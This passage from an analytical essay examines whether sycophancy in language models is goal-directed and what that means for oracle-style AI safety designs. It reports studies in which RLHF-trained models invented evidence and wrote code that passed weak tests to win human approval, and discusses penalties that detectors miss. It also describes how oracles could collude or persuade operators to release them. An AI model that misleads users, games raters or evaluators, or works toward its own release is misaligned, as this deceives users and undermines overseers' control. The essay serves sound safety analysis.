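The model switched from false claims to discouragement between rounds, when the researchers selected conversations and trained it on them. Its weights were fixed while it talked to users, and the filter ran only after the conversations had ended. The ratings guided each training update, and the model keeps the resulting behavior unless someone trains it again.

The training process therefore got around the filter only in the sense that it reinforced whatever still received good ratings, and it would be misleading to say that the model did so. In a commercial product, the company is also part of the system that adapts, because it decides what feedback to collect, when to retrain and which version to release. Its staff can foresee how a change will affect users, so the whole system may involve planning even if the model does none. A company can also act against sycophancy,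 as OpenAI did when it withdrew its GPT-4o update.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed how an outer process can favour an effect that the learner inside it ignores. They studied systems that can improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender could predict clicks more accurately by learning about its users, or by changing them so that their clicks become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training.

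One of their tests was a game in which an agent chose to cooperate or defect in each round. Cooperating lowered that round's reward by half a point but raised the next round's by one point. An agent that always cooperated therefore averaged zero, while one that always defected averaged minus half a point. The researchers trained agents to maximise only the current round's reward, which should make them defect, and with ordinary training they nearly always did.

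They then trained many agents side by side and periodically replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each still learned only from its immediate reward. Agents that happened to cooperate started the next round in a better position, so they scored well and were copied, without any agent having to work out that cooperating would increase its later rewards.

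Most chatbot training resembles the inner part of this experiment, because it scores each answer straight away. Training rewards an answer's effect on the rating, and any effect on what the user believes next week is a by-product. Carroll similarly distinguishes accidental from incentivised influence, and notes that most recommender systems optimise only for the next click. But if a company trains several versions of an assistant and keeps the one whose users return most often, it adds an outer selection. This could favour a version that makes people more reliant on it, even if nobody at the company had thought of that.

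Krueger and colleagues did not test language models, so this remains a possibility. In their simulated news service, the same kind of selection made users' interests change faster and further, but the simulation assumed that reading an article makes people more interested in its topic. Even when only immediate results were scored and there was no outer selection, a common learning method called Q-learning kept cooperating in three of five runs. The agent rarely changed its move, so most of its cooperation came in the favourable rounds that followed earlier cooperation, which made cooperating look better than it was.

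The researchers also tried moving each agent to a different copy of the game after every round, so that the benefit of cooperating went to another agent. This removed most of the cooperation in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation. A company could similarly assign users at random to a different version each day, so that no version gained much from the habits it had encouraged.

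### Convincing answers and correct ones

An assistant can earn approval by being right or by seeming right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF made models with seven billion parameters better at being right or at seeming right. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program and people had ten minutes to check it.

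RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their answers more often. The increase was 6 or 9 percentage points on the story questions, depending on the reward model, and 14 points on the programs. On the story questions, when the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, people accepted about 47% of wrong answers before RLHF and 70% afterwards. The trained models invented evidence or selected it misleadingly. Their programs became harder to read and passed the simple tests that people wrote, but still failed on harder cases.

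These answers are relevant because training seems to have increased approval by making them more persuasive when it did not make them more correct. They weren't sycophantic in the sense used here, since the people judging them had not stated a view for the model to affirm.

Later work makes that result harder to interpret. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on the experiment and found that its code cut the stories short (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). In 86 to 89% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could not distinguish a correct answer from a persuasive one. When they repeated the training, the resulting language model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

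The setup had therefore left the model almost no honest way to earn reward. Chandna and colleagues gave both the model and the reward model the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy then rose from about 49% to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests training will favour correct answers when a model can find them and the reward model can recognise them.

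In a further test with the newer model and prompts but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. In the original setup, it had fallen. Lack of information alone therefore does not explain the original result.

Wen and colleagues replied in the same post that real raters don't have time to check long texts, so a reward model with limited information is realistic. They added that shortened inputs are common in widely used training software. Their critics repeated only one of the three setups and left out the human judges. The critics also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original experiment still shows that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models, but it is weak evidence about RLHF when the model and the reward model have the information they need.

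### Penalties for agreement

If blocking one form of sycophancy always made another grow to replace it, penalising agreement would be pointless. Shapira and colleagues worked out what a penalty should do in theory. They looked for the smallest change to training that would stop a model from agreeing with false beliefs more often than the base policy does. The solution is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer:

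penalty = (1/β) × log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

The weight is exp(β × r), as in the covariance theorem. If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero. In the litter example with gentle and blunt corrections, the penalty is about 0.39 when β = 2.

| Kind of answer | Before training | After training | After training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
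| Agrees with the poster | 30% | 48% | 30% |
| Corrects gently | 35% | 31% | 42% |
| Corrects bluntly | 35% | 21% | 28% |

Agreement returns to 30%, while gentle correction rises above its original level. There are about three gentle corrections for every two blunt ones with or without the penalty, so the answers that no longer agree have been divided in the existing proportions. A thermostat-like process would have compensated for the lost approval by making a larger share of the corrections gentle.

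Training can penalise only the agreement that a detector catches. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is often implicit or depends on selective framing, and that training may exploit a detector's mistakes. Suppose that 28% of the base policy's answers agree openly and another 2% agree through selective framing that the detector misses. The penalty holds open agreement at 28%, but hidden agreement keeps its full reward and rises to about 4%. If the developer repeats the process, starting from the trained model each time and adjusting the penalty, hidden agreement reaches about 8% after the second round and 15% after the third, while detected agreement stays at 28%.

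The booking experiment went much the same way, with a filter that caught false claims but missed discouragement. Whether a remedy causes something like compensation therefore depends on what it misses and how long training continues afterwards. A penalty on every rewarded form of sycophancy would leave no such route, but no detector can identify all of those forms.

Penalties have worked in at least one experiment, which Shapira and colleagues cite. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Best-of-N selection doesn't change the model, so other habits have little chance to grow over successive rounds. Shapira and colleagues did not test their own penalty on a model.

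### Sycophancy in current models

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but adds a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that it also watches for the opposite fault. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, but that finding is much broader than sycophancy.

In the independent tests by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Sonnet 5 adopted the user's position far more often than Opus 5 did, even though the same company released both models in the same year.

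Vladimir Gubailovsky reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* on a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models change over time. Nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three grew worse, including sycophancy.

BNT News describes a different approach in *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*. A team in Würzburg wrote 192 questions in which someone describes and justifies their own manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour and asks whether it is all right. The chatbots challenged the behaviour in nine out of ten cases. Some agreed mainly in moral grey areas, such as telling a partner a white lie to avoid an argument. These models were at least a year old, and each test was a single question and answer. The problem persists in the newest models, according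 to the same report, since the latest Gemini misses the score that Google considers well balanced.

A penalty for open agreement would be least reliable in grey areas, where there is no clear error to detect. TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert* describes an informal test that shows another way sycophancy can persist. The reporter argued with the free version of ChatGPT about climate change. At first ChatGPT called false claims "partly right", but as the reporter pushed harder, it began to reply with "No" and kept to the scientific consensus. When the reporter turned to emotional appeals, it apologised for defending its earlier answers and said the claims had merit, though it did not fully concede the argument.

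ChatGPT might score well for that conversation on factual accuracy alone, but not if the score also counted apologies and reassurance. A separate heuristic for upset users would explain the apologies as well as a switch from one kind of sycophancy to another, because the reporter had also changed the kind of pressure. The test also doesn't show whether these apologies have become more common as developers have trained models to stand firm on facts. To find out, researchers would have to measure open agreement and reassurance with the same prompts in successive versions of an assistant. If reassurance increased only when developers penalised open agreement, that would be evidence of compensation. If it stayed the same, it would more likely be a behaviour that the penalty had never covered.

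## What definitions of goal-directedness say about sycophancy

An assistant can steadily push its users in one direction without trying another way when one is blocked. Whether such an assistant has a goal depends on the definition, and researchers have not agreed on one. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how people evaluate AI agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found that even "agent" has no standard meaning. They count goal-directed behaviour as one of five dimensions of being an agent, and describe it as the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. The older literature they review includes "reactive" agents, which have no internal picture of the world and respond to stimuli by fixed rules. In that usage, a model made entirely of heuristics is still an agent, so calling an assistant an agent does little to establish whether it has a goal.

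### Goals as useful predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a goal if treating it as having one is a good way to predict its behaviour. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes the stance as a level of explanation for systems too complex to explain through their physics or design.

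Anyone who assumes that GPT-4o wants to please the litterer will expect its "No", its compliment and its complaint about the missing bins. An ordinary user can't predict the reply from the model's billions of weights, so it is useful for that user to ascribe this desire to the model.

Sycophancy could be explained by a goal of pleasing users, but also by the simple rule "agree with whatever view the user states", which describes a habit rather than a goal. The two explanations sometimes predict different behavior. If recent commercial models had the goal, they should have agreed less when it was clear that only a private grader would read their answers. They didn't, which fits the rule better. The goal better explains Allan Brooks's long conversation, in which ChatGPT argued against his doubts instead of agreeing with them.

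Dennett's view can accommodate both results because, as Rajcic and Søgaard point out, several ascriptions can be valid at once if each predicts well in its own context. But then whether an assistant counts as having a goal depends partly on what the observer knows. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* that people may explain a system by its goals when they have no better model of it. People once explained the complexity of living things by intelligent design, and natural selection later gave them more detailed predictions without assuming a designer. A full account of how assistants come to agree with users could likewise make it unnecessary to explain that agreement by a goal of pleasing them.

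### When the rules change

Shah's own proposal is that calling a system goal-directed means predicting that it will do whatever serves the goal in situations that are new to it. He compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One uses the minimax algorithm, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies and picks the move with the best guaranteed outcome. The other uses a lookup table that lists a move for every position. They play identically until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The minimax program still plays perfectly, while the lookup table program keeps making rows and loses to almost anyone.

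A sycophantic assistant is more flexible than a lookup table, since it agrees with users about subjects that probably never came up in its training. But a new subject is like a new position in a board game played by the same rules. Changing what pleases the user, or removing the user from the audience, would be like changing the rules. When experimenters removed the user from the audience, models kept agreeing with factual mistakes at about the same rate, as a lookup table would.

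Small open models also yielded when users merely expressed a wish, which is equally consistent with a goal of pleasing users and with obeying an instruction. No comparable test exists for cases where a model approves of a user's conduct, so on Shah's account it is unknown whether GPT-4o's reply about the litter served a goal.

Pleasing someone also seems to count as a goal. Shah at first excluded systems that look goal-directed only because they follow another agent's wishes. A commenter objected that "do what this other agent likes" is as much a goal as any other, and a reply in the thread drops the exclusion but keeps the distinction between one's own goals and other people's. The commenter seems right, because a system can pursue its own wishes or someone else's flexibly or rigidly, though whose wishes it serves affects how dangerous it is.

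### Planning and consequences

Other definitions depend on what happens inside the system. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) list six criteria for goal-directed systems from the AI researcher Richard Ngo: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (judging possible plans by their outcomes), scale, coherence and flexibility. They add that each criterion leaves room for interpretation.

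Assistants meet some of these criteria in part. The models in the audience experiment could identify who would read their answers, which takes a little self-awareness. In a side task, they also picked the option that earned more points given the audience, so they can choose by consequences, but they don't seem to do so when they agree with a false claim. The evidence on coherence also counts against a goal, at least in small models, because researchers could increase or decrease agreement and praise separately. On scale, no experiment has found a model that flatters a user today to produce an effect next month.

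In an interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo also said that a system in a narrow domain can memorise a set of heuristics, while long time horizons, varied environments or scarce data require something that is not just memorised. An assistant can please users on nearly every subject with the same narrow skill, because the user's opinion is usually in the prompt and agreeing with it takes no knowledge of the subject. Heuristics should be enough for that, but probably not for persuading a particular user of a particular belief over several months.

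If having a goal requires planning, the five-premise argument fails regardless of the experimental results. Its third premise is that the model does not plan its effect on users, and its fourth is that the resulting push is goal-directedness. Both can be true only under a definition of goal-directedness that does not require planning.

### If answers had different effects

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares on slippery ice. The mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse should head right. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side, a mouse that knows this and wants the cheese will head left. By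 contrast, a rock that happens to fit a pipe is ideal for blocking the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues call such a system accidentally optimal.

The assistant's action is its answer, and one effect of that answer is the user's reaction. Telling a model that the user won't see the answer removes this effect, much as extra ice changes where the mouse ends up. The models still agreed with factual errors about as often, so by this test they were not trying to influence the user's reaction. But the same models changed their choices in the side task when the audience affected their points. A model can be an agent with respect to one outcome and not another, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model as a whole is goal-directed.

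Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on whether it includes the process that created it. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat keeps working as before, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together do count. The same is true of reinforcement learning. A trained model's weights no longer change, but training in a different environment would have produced a different model. A commenter made a similar point about Shah's lookup table, since someone's goal had to determine which moves went into it, even if that goal isn't inside the program.

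RLHF and the assistant it produces are together an agent in this sense, and they pursue a high score from the reward model. If the reward model had favoured correction over agreement, training would have produced a different assistant. As long as raters judge only the answer, what users later believe doesn't affect which assistant training produces, so the influence on their beliefs is a by-product.

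This depends on where the scores come from. Some researchers proposed rewarding a recommender system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that the system would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that engineers usually fit such a model to past clicks, which partly reflect how earlier users' opinions shifted in response to recommendations. If those users had reacted differently, the predictions would have been different, and so would the trained recommender. The recommender could therefore still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

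A reward model for an assistant could have the same flaw. If it learns from users' ratings after an hour-long conversation with the assistant, and the conversation has changed their views in ways that affect those ratings, training would adapt to how the assistant changes beliefs. Ratings from people who see one answer to someone else's question contain much less information about those changes.

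### A score for the goal of approval

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They measure how much better a system's choices can be predicted by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random. A goal alone doesn't determine how competently a system pursues it, so they consider every level of success the system could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that reaches it, because that policy adds the fewest assumptions. Of these policies, they keep the one that best predicts the system's choices.

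Suppose an assistant can either agree with a user or correct them. Users approve whenever it agrees, approval is worth +1 and disapproval −1, and the assistant agrees 80% of the time. For a single choice, the candidate policies have the form

probability of agreeing = exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β))

where β is now the assumed competence. At β = log 2, or about 0.69, this gives 2/2.5, or 80%, which fits the assistant exactly. The score is the average log-probability that this policy gives to the assistant's choices, minus the figure for random guessing:

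0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

The score is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. MacDermott and colleagues get the same 0.19 for a mouse that heads towards its cheese 80% of the time. With two options, the score ranges from zero for a coin flip to 0.69 for a system that always makes the best choice.

The score measures evidence for the goal hypothesis over a coin flip. On average, each answer multiplies the odds by about 1.2, so 24 answers typically raise them a hundredfold. Scores also add up across decisions. If a reply involves five choices, such as whether to agree, praise or soften, and the assistant makes the pleasing choice 80% of the time in each, the total is 0.96 nats, provided the choices matter equally for approval. The score only compares a goal with random behaviour, and nobody thinks assistants answer at random. The serious alternative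 to a goal is a set of heuristics, which could produce exactly the same score, even though the total seems to fit the idea that many small habits amount to a goal.

Even a ruler could score above zero for goal-directedness. Suppose a ruler's end has worn unevenly, so that four in five boards measured with it come out too short and the fifth comes out too long. The ruler scores 0.19 for the goal of making short boards. If every board came out too short, it would score the maximum of 0.69.

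The ruler's supposed goal never changes sides, whereas the mouse has to follow the cheese from left to right. This difference matters because an assistant that 80% of the time tells users they were in the right, whatever they think of themselves, scores zero for approval as a goal if half of them want to hear that they were wrong. But even a short script could follow users' opinions, by finding the opinion in each prompt and repeating it four times out of five.

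| System | Supposed goal | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that agrees 80% of the time | Approval | 0.19 |
| Script that repeats the user's view 80% of the time | Approval | 0.19 |
| Assistant that contradicts users 80% of the time | Approval | 0.19 |
| Truthful assistant whose users are right 80% of the time | Approval | 0.19 |
| Ruler that makes 80% of boards too short | Short boards | 0.19 |

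The contrarian assistant is in the table because the measure doesn't distinguish between pursuing a goal and avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that this can be fixed by making the score negative when the system does worse than chance. The truthful assistant shows why it helps to test with users who are wrong. With all users, it scores 0.19 for approval and 0.69 for accuracy, so accuracy explains its behaviour better. With only mistaken users, it never agrees, and its signed score for approval falls to −0.69.

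The measure gives mixed results on the experiments already described. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's position 78% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time. If we treat each response as a choice between adopting the position and not, their signed scores are about 0.17 and −0.18. The eleven models that Cheng and colleagues tested cleared 51% of the Reddit posters whom the community had blamed, which scores almost exactly zero against a coin flip. That is hard to accept as a measure of their sycophancy, since the community had cleared none of these posters. When users asked for advice, 87% of the models' explicit verdicts approved of the user, which scores 0.31, but some of that approval was probably deserved.

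The score also depends on how hard the goal is. In a simulated grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues measured optimal players whose goal covered between one and four squares along each of two edges. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8 as the goal grew from one square to three along each edge, and was 18.9 at four. Success at an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it. Many different answers will please a user, so pleasing one is weaker evidence of pursuing that goal than persuading a sceptic of one specific opinion would be.

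The score also doesn't separate a system's goal from things that merely accompany it. A theorem in the same paper shows that if a system can reach a goal only through something else, it scores at least as high for that intermediate thing as for the goal. For example, if users rated answers purely by how confident they felt afterwards, an assistant would score at least as high for affecting that confidence as for gaining approval. The theorem doesn't apply if raters also react directly to an answer's wording, so a high score for approval would not then imply a high score for affecting users' beliefs.

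MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can change when a system meets new situations, and suggest applying it to experiments in which researchers intervene, as Kenton and colleagues do. Suppose the assistant that agrees 80% of the time gives half its answers to users and half to a private grader, and agrees equally often in both cases. A habit of agreement predicts both halves equally well, but the goal of approval predicts the private answers no better than a coin flip, so the average score for that goal falls to 0.10.

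### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of this kind can be objective, partly because goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, relief from hunger or only the protein. Likewise, an assistant that agrees 80% of the time might be trying to win approval, keep the user comfortable or avoid an argument. Any of these goals that always coincides with agreement will get the same score.

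They also object that such calculations assume a single agent in an otherwise passive environment. If two mice each try to anticipate the other, the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. Conversations with assistants partly share this problem, because users choose what to reveal and sometimes phrase a question to get reassurance.

They think looking inside the system doesn't help, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal and part of the goal may lie outside the system. A mouse can learn to find cheese while representing only something yellow. Similarly, a model that earns approval may represent only the opinion in the prompt. To show how hard it is to identify goals from internals, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. Classifiers trained to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned did no better than chance. This is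 limited evidence about language models, because the networks were simple and the classifiers used only their weights, not their activations.

They conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system. This seems right about the 0.19, which depends on the choice of goal and alternatives. But some questions about goals still have factual answers. After researchers choose which goal to test, they can still find that a model agrees just as often when there is nobody to please.

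In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had more success inside a model by combining both kinds of test. They had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square. Its moves were less often optimal on larger grids and those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. A probe trained on the model's internal activity could reconstruct a rough map of the grid, with about 70% of cells correct. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Many of the model's errors therefore seem to come from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

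The probes also detected signs of a plan. After the model had reasoned, a probe could predict its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model reasoned, a probe could correctly predict all five of its next moves 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The causal evidence was weaker. Replacing activity in a single layer did not change the model's moves, and only changes across all layers at once did.

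The finding closest to sycophancy is that the model sometimes picked up a key it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. So a model that plans its route can also have a habit that leads it away from its goal. An assistant's agreement could be such a habit, even if the assistant plans other parts of its answer.

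This approach worked partly because the researchers had given the model its goal. With sycophancy, nobody knows in advance whether the model has a goal. Researchers could still use the comparison with decoded beliefs, by estimating from a model's activity how it predicts the litterer will react and checking whether its verdict follows that prediction even when it is wrong.

### Intent and manipulation

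Not every system with a goal manipulates people, and some would say that manipulation doesn't require a goal. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) distinguishes four things that people conflate: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training, but it may not act on that incentive. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses a definition of intent that requires more than an incentive. The system must behave in a way that we can understand as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. The difference matters legally because the Act's prohibition concerns manipulative techniques used "purposefully".

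Training on approval probably created an incentive for replies like the one GPT-4o gave the litterer. Whether there was intent is unknown. The influence was probably covert in effect, since people who talked to an approving AI often described it as fair. The harm in this case was small, and in economic decisions people chose more accurately with an ordinary, mildly sycophantic assistant than they did alone.

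Many definitions of manipulation include an aim. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. It cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people into harmful decisions without being told which tactics to use. This definition does not cover a model that agrees out of habit, because it has no objective to hide, unless a company's interest in returning customers counts as one.

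According to *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, the most influential view is that manipulation is hidden influence. Taken literally, this view does not require intention. The reply can persuade the litterer because he does not know that it would have taken the park keeper's side just as readily, and the effect on him is the same whether or not it was planned.

Hidden influence alone is arguably too broad a definition of manipulation. Sunshine may make people more generous without their noticing, but the weather does not manipulate them. A comment on Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* argues that an oracle which never models the effects of its answers could not be manipulative, because manipulation requires such a model. This requirement excludes the weather, but it also excludes a chatbot that uses a fixed rule to select true facts that suit its user, and that user can end up as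 misled as someone who was deliberately manipulated.

A middle position adds the incentive that Carroll and colleagues describe. Hidden influence would count as manipulation only if the behaviour exists because it was rewarded for its effect on people. Sunshine that makes people generous would not count, because that effect earns no reward, but sycophancy might, because raters' approval may well have rewarded agreement. This definition still requires no intention, but it depends on a model's training history, so a habit of agreeing learned entirely from internet text would not qualify. Like the hidden-influence view, it also misses flattery that people notice and fall for anyway.

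### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies each definition to the model as it answers, leaving out the training that produced it.

| Definition | The model has a goal if | Agreeing with factual mistakes | Approving of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Assuming the goal predicts it well | Roughly, but a habit predicts better | Yes, until a better explanation appears |
| Shah | It still serves the goal when the rules change | No, on present evidence | Untested |
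| Ngo | It plans and judges outcomes, among other criteria | Probably not | Unknown |
| Kenton and colleagues | It would act differently if its actions had other effects | No, on present evidence | Untested |
| MacDermott and colleagues | The goal predicts it better than chance (a matter of degree) | 0.17 for Sonnet 5, −0.18 for Opus 5 | About 0 to 0.31, depending on the questions |

Better experiments would remove some of the uncertainty. For example, an audience test on the litter post would help settle whether the model's sycophancy is goal-directed under Shah's definition and under that of Kenton and colleagues. Ngo's criteria would also require evidence that the model had compared possible reactions before it answered.

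Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. The script that repeats the user's view four times in five is simple enough that its programmer could explain every line. It still scores 0.19 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, but has no goal by Ngo's criteria or Kenton and colleagues' test. MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal summarises behaviour, while the other definitions concern whether the behaviour would change if its consequences changed, or what produces it. Whether to include the training process is also a choice about what to call the system, and under Kenton and colleagues' test that choice alone can change the answer from no goal to a goal.

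The fourth premise is therefore true on the weaker definitions. On the stronger ones, it is probably false for factual agreement if the definitions are applied to the model alone. Even where the premise is true, it only supports the claim that the system aims at approval. Showing that the system aims to influence users' beliefs would require evidence that its behaviour or training adapts when the same answers affect those beliefs differently. Ordinary ratings of single answers give training little information about such effects, but ratings collected after long conversations might give it more.

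## What an oracle must lack to be safe

The fifth premise is that a goal such as winning approval defeats the reason for thinking an oracle safe. Whether it does depends on what could go wrong with an oracle. One danger is loss of control. An oracle might select its answers for their effects, and an answer that persuaded its operators to give it more power could serve almost any aim it had. Another danger is distortion. An oracle's answers might consistently lean one way and mislead the people who rely on them, without being selected for that effect.

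A ship can run aground because iron near the compass pulls the needle aside, or because wreckers have bribed the pilot. Once the captain has measured the compass error, he can correct every later reading. A bribed pilot is harder to deal with, because he will steer correctly whenever the captain is checking.

Present evidence suggests that models don't agree with a user's factual mistakes in order to influence the user, since recent models agreed about as often when the user would not see the answer. Nobody has yet tested whether the same is true when models approve of a user's conduct.

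Calling sycophancy a goal doesn't settle which danger it poses. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By the paper's account, even a classifier that gives one class double weight has a preference. Suppose a spam filter's evidence makes a message 40% likely to be spam. Doubling the weight of "spam" changes the odds from 2 to 3 into 4 to 3, so the filter reports 57%. Approval training created the same kind of preference in the litter example, where it multiplied the weight of agreeing answers by 2.72. The fourth premise is therefore true by this definition. The fifth remains open, because a spam filter with such a preference will never try to obtain more email.

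### Answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) examines loss of control under worst-case assumptions. The oracle maximises its reward, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and release brings the highest reward. Under these assumptions, any oracle that can find such an answer will give it.

Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, takes away the reward for persuading anyone. An operator asks about something that people can measure later, such as a company's profit. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then does anyone read the answer. Occasionally, at random, the answer stays hidden, and an automatic judge waits for the true figure and gives a reward such as

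reward = −(true value − answer)²

An honest forecast earns the highest reward on average, because this reward peaks when the answer is the expected value. A manipulative answer gains nothing, because the reward counts only if nobody has read the answer and is otherwise zero, whatever readers do next.

We can't measure whether the litterer was wrong, but we can measure the share of Reddit voters who blame him. If that share turns out to be 90%, a flattering forecast of 20% scores −0.49 and an accurate one scores zero, so training would tend to remove sycophancy on this question.

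That improvement comes from the judge, though, not from hiding the answers. If the hidden answers went to a reward model trained on raters' choices, the oracle would still have no reason to seek release, but the reward would favour agreement as much as before. Ordinary RLHF already comes close to this arrangement, because raters usually judge answers to somebody else's question, and it still produces sycophantic assistants. Hiding answers protects against loss of control, but whether the answers are distorted depends on what the score measures.

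The design also restricts what people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an oracle will give useful answers about a medical treatment only if someone tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden. The litterer can learn from the oracle what voters will say, but not whether they are right. Questions about personal conduct, where sycophancy has some of its clearest effects on users, mostly have no measurable answer.

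In the comments on the online post *Oracle paper*, one critic asked what would happen if the oracle gave the manipulative answer every time, since someone would eventually read it. The reply was that the reward covers a single answer, so the oracle has no interest in the long term. The critic asked whether this just assumes that the AI will "play nice", and was told that designers choose the reward and can train the oracle one answer at a time.

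That reply is right about the reward but doesn't show what the system learns. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, point out that an oracle that cares about its later answers can do just as well on historical training data as one that cares only about the current answer. They think training is more likely to produce the second kind, which is safer, but they know of no way to guarantee it.

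### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no", which leaves almost no room for a persuasive message.

The designers also have to score each answer before asking for the next. Suppose they trust messages of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If the designers can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous ten-bit message, and both gain if the message leads to their release.

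An oracle can be sycophantic even if it can only choose from a list of short answers. When the litterer asks whether he was wrong, it can still answer "no". The restriction removes praise, reassurance, softened criticism and selective argument. In the five-heuristic example, this leaves only agreement and reduces the push from 0.5 to 0.1 in log-odds. But when researchers gave models opposite hints and allowed only one-word answers, most of the models still leaned towards the user.

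Small influences can also add up without collusion. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, reports that each conveyed, in effect, only which side a fact supported were enough to make users certain of falsehoods.

A yes-or-no answer can even release the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this highly unlikely, which seems right if the question is about share prices. But suppose an operator who wants to connect the oracle to the internet asks it whether that would be safe. A sycophantic oracle says yes, and the operator connects it, even though nothing in the oracle was aimed at that result.

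Scoring can also reintroduce a reward for approval. For an oracle that advises on which research project to fund, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both its choice and a project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice did. They let this judgment be entirely subjective. This allows subtler questions, but an oracle could then earn reward by choosing projects the judges already liked.

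### Forecasts that make themselves true

The low-bandwidth oracle's operators see every answer before they score it, so an answer can change what it predicts. This kind of distortion doesn't require a wish to please anyone.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the problem by training a small network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If the forecast stayed hidden, each company earned a fixed amount. If the public saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. They trained the network only on hidden forecasts. Its error on those fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong because publishing them changed the profits.

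The table applies their rule to a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast.

| Published forecast | Resulting profit |
|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 8.88 | 9.53 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |

Only a forecast of 10.5 comes true, so an oracle trained for accuracy on published forecasts should learn to give that number. Giving it raises the company's profit by 75%, even if nobody intended to help the company.

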